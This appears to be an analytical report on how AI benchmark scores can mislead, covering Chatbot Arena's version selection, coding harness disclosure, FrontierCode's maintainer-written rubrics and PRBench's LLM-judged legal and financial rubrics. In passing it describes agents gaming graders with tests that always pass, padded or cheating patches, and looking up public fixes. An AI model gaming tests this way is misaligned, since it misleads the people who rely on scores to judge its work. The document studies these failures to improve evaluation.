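| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the inflation in the best version's score comes from the first few versions tested. It is also proportional to the standard error of the scores, so four times as many votes per version would halve it.

Singh and colleagues checked the effect on the live site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. That is true, but a developer can still benefit from noise by picking the higher score.

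The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. From their simulation, Singh and colleagues report an advantage of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The arithmetic above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's estimate of the advantage from luck alone is much more accurate.

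Gains of 50 or 100 points are possible only if the versions really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the site's technical reply, says the simulation fails to separate such differences from luck, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Real differences and luck usually both contribute to the best score. If each varies by about 10 points across 27 versions, the best score will be about 28 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck and will disappear in a new test.

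Chatbot Arena's defence holds for the part of a score gain that is real, but only if the developer releases the winning version, which Meta did not do. Even a real gain in votes may come from emoticons and formatting, as part of Maverick's evidently did.

### Why better grading does not help, and what does

A better rubric would grade each answer more fairly, but some versions would still score higher by luck, because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks and a model's answers vary from run to run. More consistent grading can reduce that luck, and with it the developer's gain from publishing only the best score. But even if a perfect grader had scored the experimental Maverick accurately, buyers would still have received a different model. Hidden test items have the same limitation, because a developer can pick the highest-scoring version without seeing any questions.

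Remedies have to address who submits which versions and which results are published. Requiring developers to register every version before testing would keep them from quietly dropping the bad results. If the site then published all the scores, readers could see that the winner was one of 27 versions and discount its score accordingly. Singh and colleagues called for permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and for a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time.

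A fresh test of the released model removes the luck from its score, even if nobody knows how many versions came before. It also reveals whether the model tested earlier was a different one. But the luck is fully removed only if the old votes no longer count. If luck made a score 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones reduces the excess to 7.5 points, while counting only the new votes reduces it to zero on average.

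LMArena has adopted some of this. From May 2025, it marked a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. A developer who stopped at 10 could still keep an expected gain of 15 points, according to the table above. LMArena also promised to release all the votes behind its public ranking and to list the models it retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the site had dropped without notice.

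By April 2026, when the site published Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it had dropped the threshold of 10. Any score that includes votes from before a model's release is now preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Another rule addresses what Meta did with Maverick. A developer who wants a model ranked shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and the site removes the model if the released version differs.

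The rules do not require the site to discard the old votes, although it can. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test many versions, withdraw any of them, and receive the results in private. The site also gives them conversation data from those tests. The 2026 rules therefore deal fairly well with luck and swapped models, but developers who test the most still get more feedback than anyone else.

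### Undisclosed settings in coding scores

When companies run benchmarks themselves, no outside operator can enforce rules like these. An agent's score depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and time limits. A developer can try several harnesses and publish the best result, which is the same kind of selection as testing several models and publishing the best one.

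Critics have accused companies of this, so far without proof. Reiter (2025) alleged that OpenAI had gamed SWE-bench Verified for its o1 model, after the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran the benchmark and got much lower scores. Reiter accepted that OpenAI's changes to the set-up might be justified, but argued that they made comparison with other systems meaningless.

The argument returned in September 2026, when four companies released models in the same week. They announced scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE of 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) argues that these scores cannot be ranked, because the companies used different set-ups and only partly disclosed them. Google and Meta openly took rivals' scores from public leaderboards or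 from the rivals themselves. Marie infers that OpenAI copied Anthropic's figures, because OpenAI's table repeats whole rows of them. Marie worries that a company may tune the set-up for its own new model and compare the result with older or less favourable scores for other companies' models.

The published figures show that scores depend on the test set-up. On AutomationBench, a test for agents, Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for its own Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. The figures don't show that anyone cheated. Meta gave its competitor's model a higher score than Anthropic did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the accusation were true, though on another benchmark Meta scored Opus 5 seven points lower than Anthropic did.

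It is unclear how much a developer could gain by choosing the harness. Marie cites an older experiment in which a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran newer models on 80 private tasks, once with their developer's own harness and once with a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% with Anthropic's harness and 50.0% with the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 showed an equally small difference. But Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse than the neutral one on repairs to existing software and 23.7 points better on contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, and only 19 were contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test. If that test confirms it, a developer could gain a good deal by matching the harness to the benchmark.

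Time limits can also affect scores. Of 81 runs that Arjmandi's system stopped for taking too long, 22 had already produced a working patch, so the score depends on whether those 22 count.

Disclosure would resolve much of this problem. Arena already includes the reasoning level in the names of many entries, and the harness in a few. FrontierCode reports each model at its best reasoning setting, and readers can judge those scores more easily if they know the same rule applies to every model. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would have leaderboards publish their audits, their checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in their tests, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. The trail would also need to record every version and setting the developer tried, or it would miss selective reporting.

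## FrontierCode: rubrics written by the maintainers of the code

Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In June 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch, using grading criteria the maintainers write themselves. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models, so it ranks its products against those of rivals and suppliers, on tasks that outsiders can't see.

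### Tasks, blockers and scores

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers who maintain those projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They chose the tasks by hand, some from changes that had taken several pull requests and others from free-form requests. The model gets a description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. It has to infer everything else from the code, as a new contributor would.

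Each task has a rubric of 20 to 40 criteria, with about 3,000 criteria in all, according to comments on Hacker News by swyx, a member of the team. The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and marks it as a blocker if they would refuse a patch that failed it. Blockers can concern speed or the size of the change as well as correctness, while non-blockers cover matters such as style and readability. A run that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other run scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

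Cognition also publishes a pass rate, the share of runs that clear every blocker. Since all other runs score zero, dividing the average score by the pass rate gives the average score of the runs that passed. On 30 June, Cognition (2026) announced a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% for Claude Sonnet 5, so its passing patches averaged 93%. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, had a pass rate of 63.6% and a score of 58.2%, according to traeai, a site that collects posts about AI. Its passing patches averaged 92%. For these two models at least, passing patches lost very little on the non-blockers, so the overall scores depended mostly on the blockers.

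Cognition calls the full set of tasks Extended, the 100 hardest tasks Main, and the 50 hardest Diamond. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3%. About a week later, the newsletter Critical Insights put Claude Fable 5 at roughly 31% on Diamond.

### How the grader checks a patch

Lu and colleagues divide quality into six parts: correct behaviour, no damage to existing functions, a clean build, useful tests, limited scope, and readable code that follows the project's conventions. The grader covers these with six kinds of check.

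| Check | How it works | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | The grader adds the maintainer's tests to the project, runs them and removes them | Correct behaviour |
| Commands | The grader runs a command, such as the project's build or style checker, which must finish without an error | Clean build, no damage to existing functions |
| The agent's own tests on the old code | The grader runs the agent's tests on the unfixed program, where they must fail | Useful tests |
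| Adapted tests | A language model adjusts the tests to the patch, and all of them must then pass | Correct behaviour on open-ended tasks |
| Scope limits | The grader checks which files the patch touches, how much it changes, and sometimes where in a file | Limited scope |
| LLM review | An LLM judge scores the patch against a written instruction, and the score must reach a threshold | Readable, conventional code |

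SWE-bench already relied on injected tests, but running the agent's tests on the old code is a newer idea. An agent can write a test that passes whatever the program does, which may look diligent but catches no bugs. A test that fails on the old code has at least detected some difference, though the reason for the failure may be trivial. When a task asks for a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there yet, however little the test checks.

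Adapted tests are meant to prevent a working patch from failing because it doesn't use a name nobody could guess, like `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified. Cognition built a tool called mutagent, in which a language model edits the tests, or the program around them, to match the names and wording in the agent's patch. The tests then run as ordinary code. This should reduce false negatives, but if the model edits too freely, it may remove the condition that a wrong patch would have failed. Lu and colleagues give no error rate for the tool.

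Scope limits need less judgement. A rule can name files that the patch must not touch, or set a maximum number of changed lines, so an agent can't pass by rewriting half a module and including the right change somewhere in it. But a line limit can also reject a sound solution that is longer than the maintainer expected.

### A patch that works and scores zero

Cognition has published one example task, from the C++ project jsonschema, which prints warnings from many places in its code. The maintainer wants a single helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always writes to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. The model must write the helper and use it for every warning.

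When a warning runs over several lines, the maintainer expects one call to `LOG_WARNING()` with all the lines attached. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and sent the rest straight to standard error (`std::cerr`). The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later changed the helper to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made the single call a blocker, so Opus's patch scores zero.

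This blocker is easier to defend than the hidden function names in SWE-bench Verified, because the description tells the model to use the helper for every warning, and the second line of a warning is part of the warning. Zero is still a severe score for a problem that one review comment could have fixed. FrontierCode gives the same score to a patch like this and to one where the model got stuck, though a commenter in streamer45's thread observed that the two are very different.

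*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026), a similar benchmark, has a milder rule. Its 100 tasks are by engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance experts. If a patch fails a blocker, the grader caps its score, for example at 0.60. The score drops to zero only if the patch fails one of a few "gates", such as leaving the project's own tests alone. A patch that meets 90% of the weighted criteria but fails a blocker with that cap would get 0.60 on ExpertCrowd-SWE and zero on FrontierCode.

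Vrdoljak and colleagues chose partial credit because their tasks are so hard that four of their seven models earned full marks in only 1.0 to 3.8% of runs, a range too narrow to rank them. The same models' partial scores ranged from 32% to 40%. But with partial credit, a patch no maintainer would accept can still earn more than half the points. FrontierCode's rule therefore suits someone who plans to merge an agent's work with little review, while someone who expects to send comments back would learn more from partial credit.

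### Attacks on the rubric before release

Cognition has each author test the rubric before the task enters the benchmark. The author writes down a reason for every criterion, then plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. If such a solution passes, the rubric has a false positive and needs tightening. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference solution, and the rubric is too rigid if it rejects this one. Devin then looks for further ways to cheat the rubric.

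In the calibration step that follows, the author writes four solutions that should score at different points between 0 and 100%. Lu and colleagues explain that a rubric is harder to check than a unit test, because two correct patches may deserve different scores. Reviewers therefore compare solutions in groups to see whether the better ones score higher. A team leader and a Cognition researcher review every task, and the researchers also solve a random sample of the tasks themselves. Most tasks go through several rounds of revision.

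This process is much more demanding than SWE-bench Verified's, in which people read the tests but did not attack them. Its weakness is that the only attackers are the author, who knows the intended answer well, and an AI agent no stronger than the models of early 2026. The models now taking the test are considerably more capable and may find shortcuts that both missed.

Lu and colleagues also don't say how many attacks succeeded. Vrdoljak and colleagues give counts for their own checks. Thirty-five tasks come with alternative solutions that must pass, 30 with cheating patches that must fail, and 42 with lazy patches that must score low. On all 100 tasks, the reference solution must score 1, and both the untouched code and a patch that only adds a comment must score 0.

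### Private tasks with public solutions

Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination and offers to test any developer's model on them. It said in the launch post that it has no current plans to release them, but swyx answered "yep" when someone in streamer45's thread asked about a public release. swyx also predicted that scores on Main would pass 80% within a year, and hoped to build a separate private version from business customers' problems.

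Private tasks can still have public answers, since the projects are open source. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solution differed from the project's own fix in 60% of the tasks in version 1.0. In the other 40%, the two were the same, so anyone could find the solution in the project's history. A model might have seen it in training, and an agent with internet access could look it up.

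Version 1.1, in use by August 2026, addressed the problem of agents looking up solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if the grader flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has a similar rule and also requires developers to submit a complete record of every passing run.

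The rule works like a blocker on the agent's conduct, and it depends on the forbidden pages being correctly identified. It has no effect on a fix that the model remembers from training. Changing the reference solutions helps more with that. In version 2.0, Cognition raised the share of reference solutions that differ from the public fix to 80%, though a memorised fix would still be useful where the difference is small. ExpertCrowd-SWE guards more firmly against both looking up a fix and remembering one, because its agents work offline and its authors may not base a task on a bug that someone has already fixed in public.

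### The 81% figure

Cognition's main evidence that its grading works is one figure, 81%, which it describes in two ways. Near the top of the launch post, Lu and colleagues say FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Further down, they claim 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and they count false negatives as misclassifications too. Both statements could be true if the two kinds of error fell by the same proportion, but it seems more likely that one is a mistake. swyx repeated the version about false positives.

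The difference matters because a grader that rejected every patch would have no false positives. Each blocker makes it harder for any patch to pass, good or bad. A benchmark with many blockers can therefore have a very low false positive rate while rejecting many good patches.

An 81% lower error rate could also mean 5.7% or about 1%, depending on whether the baseline is 30% or 5%. The launch post includes a chart of error rates by benchmark, but Cognition doesn't say in the text how many runs it examined, who decided which patches were wrong, or whether the reviewers held both benchmarks to the same standard. SWE-bench Pro is also a weak benchmark to compare against. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

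No outsider seems to have checked the 81%. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary from the week of the launch, called it the real selling point "if that 81% holds up". Epoch AI copies its FrontierCode results from Cognition's leaderboard and labels the benchmark "Not enough info". *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) compares nine benchmarks but leaves FrontierCode out of half of the analysis because its data is not public.

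There also seems to be no published figure for how often the LLM judge agrees with maintainers, although swyx estimated that an LLM judges about 60% of the criteria. Swyx added that maintainers validated every criterion, but this only shows that the criteria are sensible to ask about a patch, not that the LLM judges them correctly. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave LLM judges just 0.85% of the total weight in their benchmark because they were worried about the judges' bias and reliability. Berndt and colleagues say that future research still has to validate the link between rubric scores and code quality.

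An unreliable judge does more harm when more of its criteria are blockers. Errors on style criteria barely change the score, as the figures for Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 indicate, but one wrongly failed blocker reduces it to zero. If a task had five LLM-judged blockers and the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a flawless patch on each, the patch would pass all five with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. Cognition doesn't say in its launch post how many blockers depend on the judge. Some probably do, because the `LOG_WARNING()` blocker concerns idiom, and Lu and colleagues prefer LLM grading for idiom.

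A blind review could answer most of these questions. Maintainers would receive a mix of passing and failing patches, without the scores, and say which they would merge. This would also test the claim that a patch satisfying the rubric "would actually be approved". That claim now rests on the judgement of each rubric's author, and METR found that maintainers are not always consistent.

Even a perfect prediction of what maintainers merge would not show how the code affects the project afterward. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues that the decisive measure of a coding agent is how much its code burdens the project over time. The `LOG_WARNING()` blocker is a guess about that burden, and nobody has checked whether patches that pass such blockers are easier to maintain.

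### How precise the scores are

Cognition runs each model five times per task at every reasoning setting and reports the average at the best setting. (swyx called this "pass@5", but that measure would give much higher numbers.) The launch charts had no error bars. When a commenter asked why, given that Diamond has only 50 tasks, swyx pointed to the 20 to 40 criteria for each task.

The extra criteria help less than that suggests, because one failed blocker overrides all the other criteria, so the rubric mostly yields a single verdict per run. For a model with a pass rate near 13% on 50 tasks, the standard error is between about 2 points, if the five runs on each task are completely independent, and about 5 points, if they all turn out alike. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because both attempt the same tasks, but small gaps on Diamond are weak evidence that one model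 is better. One reader noticed that Opus 4.8 scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium effort. More thinking may occasionally hurt, but chance would also explain the drop.

Publishing each model's result at its best setting adds a small upward bias, as picking the best of many versions did for Llama 4. Models with fewer settings gain less from this. swyx had looked at the data in many ways and found no meaningful effect on the ranking, but described the evidence offered to outsiders as "trust me bro". At launch, the models also ran in their developers' own harnesses.

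### From version 1.1 to 2.0

In October 2026 Cognition replaced the benchmark with version 2.0. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers. The codebases are larger, and the reference solutions change on average 67% more files and 89% more lines. Some criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the description reports a bug in one place and parallel code has the same bug, the model should fix both.

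The change created a natural experiment, because the score of a model that Cognition had tuned to the old tasks should fall more on the new ones than the score of a model that had simply become better at programming. Cognition's SWE-2 ranked third of eight models on version 1.1 Main and sixth on 2.0.

| Model | 1.1 Main | 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
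| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

Harder grading explains part of the general fall. Suppose every blocker stops the same proportion of the runs that reach it. A model that cleared all the original blockers half the time would then clear a set with 43% more blockers 37% of the time (0.5^1.43). If we treat scores as pass rates, the same calculation predicts a fall from 54.6% to 42% for Opus 5.5 and from 44.2% to 31% for Kimi K3. Opus did slightly better than predicted and Kimi did far worse. The extra blockers therefore can't explain all of the results, and the larger tasks or some earlier tuning must have affected the weaker models more.

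Comparing SWE-2 with its base model, Kimi K3, is one way to separate those two explanations. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning. If that training had only taught SWE-2 to do well on version 1.1, its lead over Kimi K3 should have disappeared on new tasks. Instead the lead grew from 5.8 points to 6.2, and SWE-2 kept 48% of its score against Kimi K3's 40%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) also reports similar leads on benchmarks that Cognition doesn't own: 4.5 points on DeepSWE, 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.

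That comparison makes SWE-2 look somewhat better than it should, because models with higher scores on version 1.1 generally kept a larger share of them. A straight line through the other seven models' scores on the two versions passes within two points of each model. It predicts about 34% on version 2.0 for a model that scored 50% on version 1.1, as SWE-2 did, but SWE-2 scored ten points lower. Conversely, SWE-2's 2.0 score would normally go with about 46% on version 1.1, so its 1.1 score looks about four points too high. Seven models is a small sample, and chance may have contributed, but none of the others is nearly as far from the line.

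Something similar happened on Terminal-Bench. SWE-2 scored 92.8% on version 2.1, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On the harder version 4 it scored 27.3%, while those two scored 55.8% and 57.9%. Cognition had no special access to either version, so the pattern can be explained without privileged knowledge of the tasks. Most plausibly, Cognition's training helped more with tasks of the size and type in the older benchmarks than with bigger ones. That would be training on the test task, in the sense used earlier, rather than contamination.

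The figures for SWE-1.7, an earlier Cognition model, are harder to dismiss. It scored 42.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, only 2.2 points behind Kimi K3, but trailed it by more than 30 points on DeepSWE (37.7% against 68.5%) and by about 14 on Terminal-Bench 4 (7.6% against 21.5%). An innocent explanation is that Cognition trains its models to write code that maintainers like, which FrontierCode rewards and DeepSWE's behavioural tests don't measure. Another possibility is that SWE-1.7 had learned what this benchmark rewards.

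Version 2.0 can't distinguish between these explanations, because Cognition built it using the same method and the same idea of good code. New tasks with the same size and number of blockers as the old ones would be a cleaner test of tuning to particular tasks. Outside maintainers would have to review the patches to detect tuning to Cognition's taste in general.

### A benchmark owner that sells models

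Cognition wants to be seen as neutral among AI companies, as reflected in the title of The Information's *Cognition Aims to Be the Switzerland of AI Agents with App Makeover*. It offers many companies' models in Devin and uses FrontierCode to promote them. Posts collected by traeai cite version 1.1 results for GPT-5.6 Sol alongside a 70% discount on using it in Devin, and call Kimi K3 the first open model to come near the frontier. Cognition can therefore profit from a high score for almost any model it offers, but a high score for SWE-2 also advertises its own research.

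Owning the benchmark helps a developer even if nobody trains on the test tasks. Its staff know which faults the graders penalize and how strictly, while a rival sees little more than a score. *FrontierCode* (2026), a Latent.Space newsletter issue whose writer helped build the benchmark, says benchmarks like this one are becoming feedback loops for improving products and training. Cognition also used earlier versions of SWE-2 to harden the graders in its training environments, much as it had used Devin to attack FrontierCode's rubrics.

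Some evidence also favours Cognition. One Hacker News commenter thought the benchmark must be honest because the company's SWE-1.6 did so badly on it. Publishing version 2.0 was more damaging to Cognition, since it put SWE-2 behind three models that it had just beaten. The coding company Cursor made a similar admission after testing models on SWE-bench Pro in a standard and a stricter set-up. Its own Composer 2.5 had the largest gap between the two scores, and Cursor said the standard score mixed coding ability with access to known fixes. Results that embarrass the company publishing them deserve more trust than flattering ones. Still, Cognition put SWE-2's 50.0% on version 1.1 in the opening paragraph of its launch announcement, and released the less flattering version 2.0 nearly seven weeks later.

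Outsiders could check much more without spoiling the current test. swyx hoped in June that an independent evaluator would run FrontierCode on its own systems. Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 of their 100 tasks with the graders and results, and kept the other 76 secret. Cognition could go further and publish any version 1.1 tasks that it no longer uses, with their rubrics, the models' patches and the judge's verdicts. Maintainers could then grade a sample of those patches, and outsiders could recalculate the 81% from the data.

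## PRBench: weighted rubrics for legal and financial advice

PRBench (Professional Reasoning Bench) uses an LLM judge to grade every criterion, because legal and financial advice cannot be checked by running code, as many of FrontierCode's criteria can. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, released the benchmark in November 2025. Anyone can download its tasks, rubrics and grading code, so outsiders can inspect the rubrics and developers can train on them.

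### How experts built the tasks

Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers held law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, based on questions they had put to chatbots or received from clients. About a quarter of the finance questions and half of the legal ones are questions a layperson would ask. In roughly 30% of tasks, the question comes at the end of a longer conversation. An open model gave the earlier answers in these conversations, and the judge grades only the final reply.

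Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, and the benchmark has 19,356 in all. The expert who wrote each criterion chose one of six levels for it, then a weight within that level's range. "Critically important" criteria carry +8 to +10 points, "important" ones +4 to +7 and "slightly important" ones +1 to +3. Three "detrimental" levels have the corresponding negative ranges, down to −10. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automatic check screened for badly written criteria.

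The scoring method comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. An LLM judge checks the reply against each criterion, and the formula from the tenant example turns the verdicts into a score.

PRBench has no blockers. Akyürek and colleagues define a critically important criterion as one that an adequate answer must meet, but each such criterion in the finance rubric below is worth at most 10 of 124 points. An answer could therefore miss one and still score 0.92.

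Akyürek and colleagues use a different formula for results by category, such as legal accuracy, because some categories in a rubric contain only negative criteria and the usual formula would then divide by zero. The alternative measures where an answer falls between the worst and best possible totals. In the tenant example, the totals run from −8 to 19, so the answer with 5 points scores 13/27, or 0.48, instead of 0.26. Even a blank answer scores 0.30. The category scores therefore look better than the headline scores, and readers can't compare the two.

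### A finance rubric and a legal rubric

A bank's liquidity coverage ratio divides the assets it can quickly turn into cash by the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress. In one public task, the user asks how to keep this ratio above the regulatory minimum after a shock to government bonds. The user then asks which early warnings and which exact steps would have prevented a failure. The rubric for the second answer has 17 criteria, including these, in paraphrase:

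| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the formula for the ratio | +10 |
| Defines one point of failure and uses it throughout | +10 |
| Gives at least three numerical warning signs | +10 |
| Lists all four steps: payment timing, same-day secured borrowing, better collateral, and asset sales or rotation | +10 |
| Explains that the warning signs come from working backwards from the point of failure | +9 |
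| States at least five key assumptions from a list of seven | +7 |
| Mentions at least two payment deadlines | +6 |
| Says that new trades that worsen liquidity should incur an extra charge | +3 |

All 17 criteria are positive, so bad advice can't lose points. Six of them, worth 48 of the 124 points, require a certain number of items. A bank treasurer would care whether the three warning signs were set at sensible levels, but the criterion only requires three numbers. A model that habitually lists many thresholds, assumptions and deadlines would do well here.

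The legal example concerns a client in New Hampshire who stood in his driveway and filmed a police officer who had searched his house without a warrant. Because the video has sound, prosecutors charged him with felony wiretapping. His lawyer asks for the best defence strategy before trial. The rubric includes these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals ruling, as the law that applies | +10 |
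| Recommends dismissal because the charge violates the First Amendment | +10 |
| Argues that the indictment fails if it does not allege a knowing state of mind | +9 |
| Says the officer could not reasonably expect privacy in the driveway | +8 |
| Says the officer could not reasonably expect privacy while searching the home | +8 |
| Says the officer had no expectation of privacy in either place, so the consent rule does not apply | +8 |
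| Suggests presenting the arguments to the prosecutor first | +3 |
| Mentions a particular case, *State v. Gerring* | "detrimental" (−4 to −7) |
| Mentions defences such as suppressing evidence or the right to a speedy trial | "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10) |

The last criterion is probably meant to penalize answers that list every standard criminal defence regardless of the facts. It would do so, but a careful lawyer could also lose at least 8 points for mentioning suppression in passing.

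### Rules for writing a criterion

Akyürek and colleagues gave the experts rules that each prevent a different grading error. The examples below are invented and use the tenant's question about a deposit.

| Rule | Example that breaks it | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A criterion gives a repayment deadline that is out of date | An accurate answer loses points |
| Atomic (one point only) | "States the deadline and mentions the small-claims court" | If the answer does only one of these, the judge may wrongly give full credit, and a strict judge gives none |
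| Binary and objective | "Explains the deadline well" | Two graders reading the same answer disagree |
| Self-contained | "States the correct deadline" | A judge that doesn't know the law may accept a wrong deadline |
| No overlap | One criterion for requesting an itemised list, another for asking the landlord to list each deduction | The rubric rewards or penalises the same point twice |
| Complete as a set | No criterion mentions the small-claims court | Useful advice earns nothing |

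Every criterion also has to describe something good or bad that is present in the answer. If a rubric gave points for "does not advise withholding rent", a blank answer would earn them.

Both published rubrics break some of these rules. The finance criterion about four steps isn't atomic, so an answer with three of the steps gets the same zero as an answer with none. In the legal rubric, the three criteria about the officer's privacy overlap heavily, so one good paragraph could earn all 24 points. An answer whose defence rests only on free speech would earn none of them.

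The wording of criteria also affects how well the judge agrees with people. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* on another Scale AI benchmark, which grades long research reports. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 1 to 4 points of macro F1, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. This is a good reason for developers not to let a model polish their rubrics, even to save money.

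### Two verdicts or three

A binary verdict gives no credit for a partly met criterion, so ResearchRubrics also tried a third verdict, "partially satisfied", worth half the points. Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three LLM judges with those of nine people who graded 303 reports. Macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

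Some of that gain would appear even if the judges graded no better, because merging two verdicts can remove disagreements but never create one. Random guessing also scores about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts, compared with 0.33 with three. Measured from those baselines, the judges achieved 46% of the possible improvement over guessing with two verdicts and 32% with three. Binary grading still leads by about 14 percentage points on this rough scale.

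Google's research agent ranked first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third under both methods, though all three scored 6 to 8 points lower with binary grading. PRBench's use of two verdicts therefore matters little for comparing systems.

### What the validation measured

After the rubrics were finished, experts who had not written them reviewed each criterion and marked "agree" or "disagree". They agreed that 93.9% were accurate, relevant and well constructed. PRBench averages nearly 18 criteria per task, so the experts disputed about one per task.

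This review could find bad criteria but not missing ones. Approving someone else's criterion is also easier than arriving at it independently. A stricter test would have two experts write separate rubrics for the same question and check whether both rubrics rank the same answers highest.

The disputed criteria may also be concentrated in the hard subsets, because a faulty rubric lowers scores just as a difficult question does. These subsets contain the 300 finance and 250 legal tasks with the lowest average scores across the models tested. OpenAI found many similar faults among the SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model kept failing. Akyürek and colleagues report only an overall agreement rate, so readers can't tell how much this problem affects PRBench.

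To choose a judge, they had two experts and three language models grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks.

| Grader | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two OpenAI models agreed with the experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other by kappa, but slightly worse by macro F1. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. Scale AI's leaderboard page reports 80.2% agreement between o4-mini and the experts, and 79.6% between the experts. These are probably raw agreement rates, since they match the kappas if chance agreement is about 50%. At either rate, the graders disagreed on about one criterion in five.

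### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other even if the resulting scores are wrong. The judge and the experts only compare the answer with the criterion. If the criterion misstates the law, they can all correctly report that an answer meets it and so award points for bad advice. They may also misread answers in the same way, for example by accepting a confident paragraph that never quite makes the required point.

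Kappa also doesn't show which way the errors go. Suppose two experts disagree on 20% of criteria because they interpret borderline answers a little differently. If neither is stricter overall, their differences largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks. A judge could also disagree with each expert on 20% of criteria, but mostly because it is more lenient toward one company's models. Its kappa might be just as high, but its ranking of the models would be wrong.

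Akyürek and colleagues pooled PRBench's agreement figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Separate figures would help, because the judge, o4-mini, comes from the same company as GPT-5. The researchers could also have asked the experts to discuss their disagreements and settle on one verdict, which would be a better standard for the judge than either expert's verdict alone.

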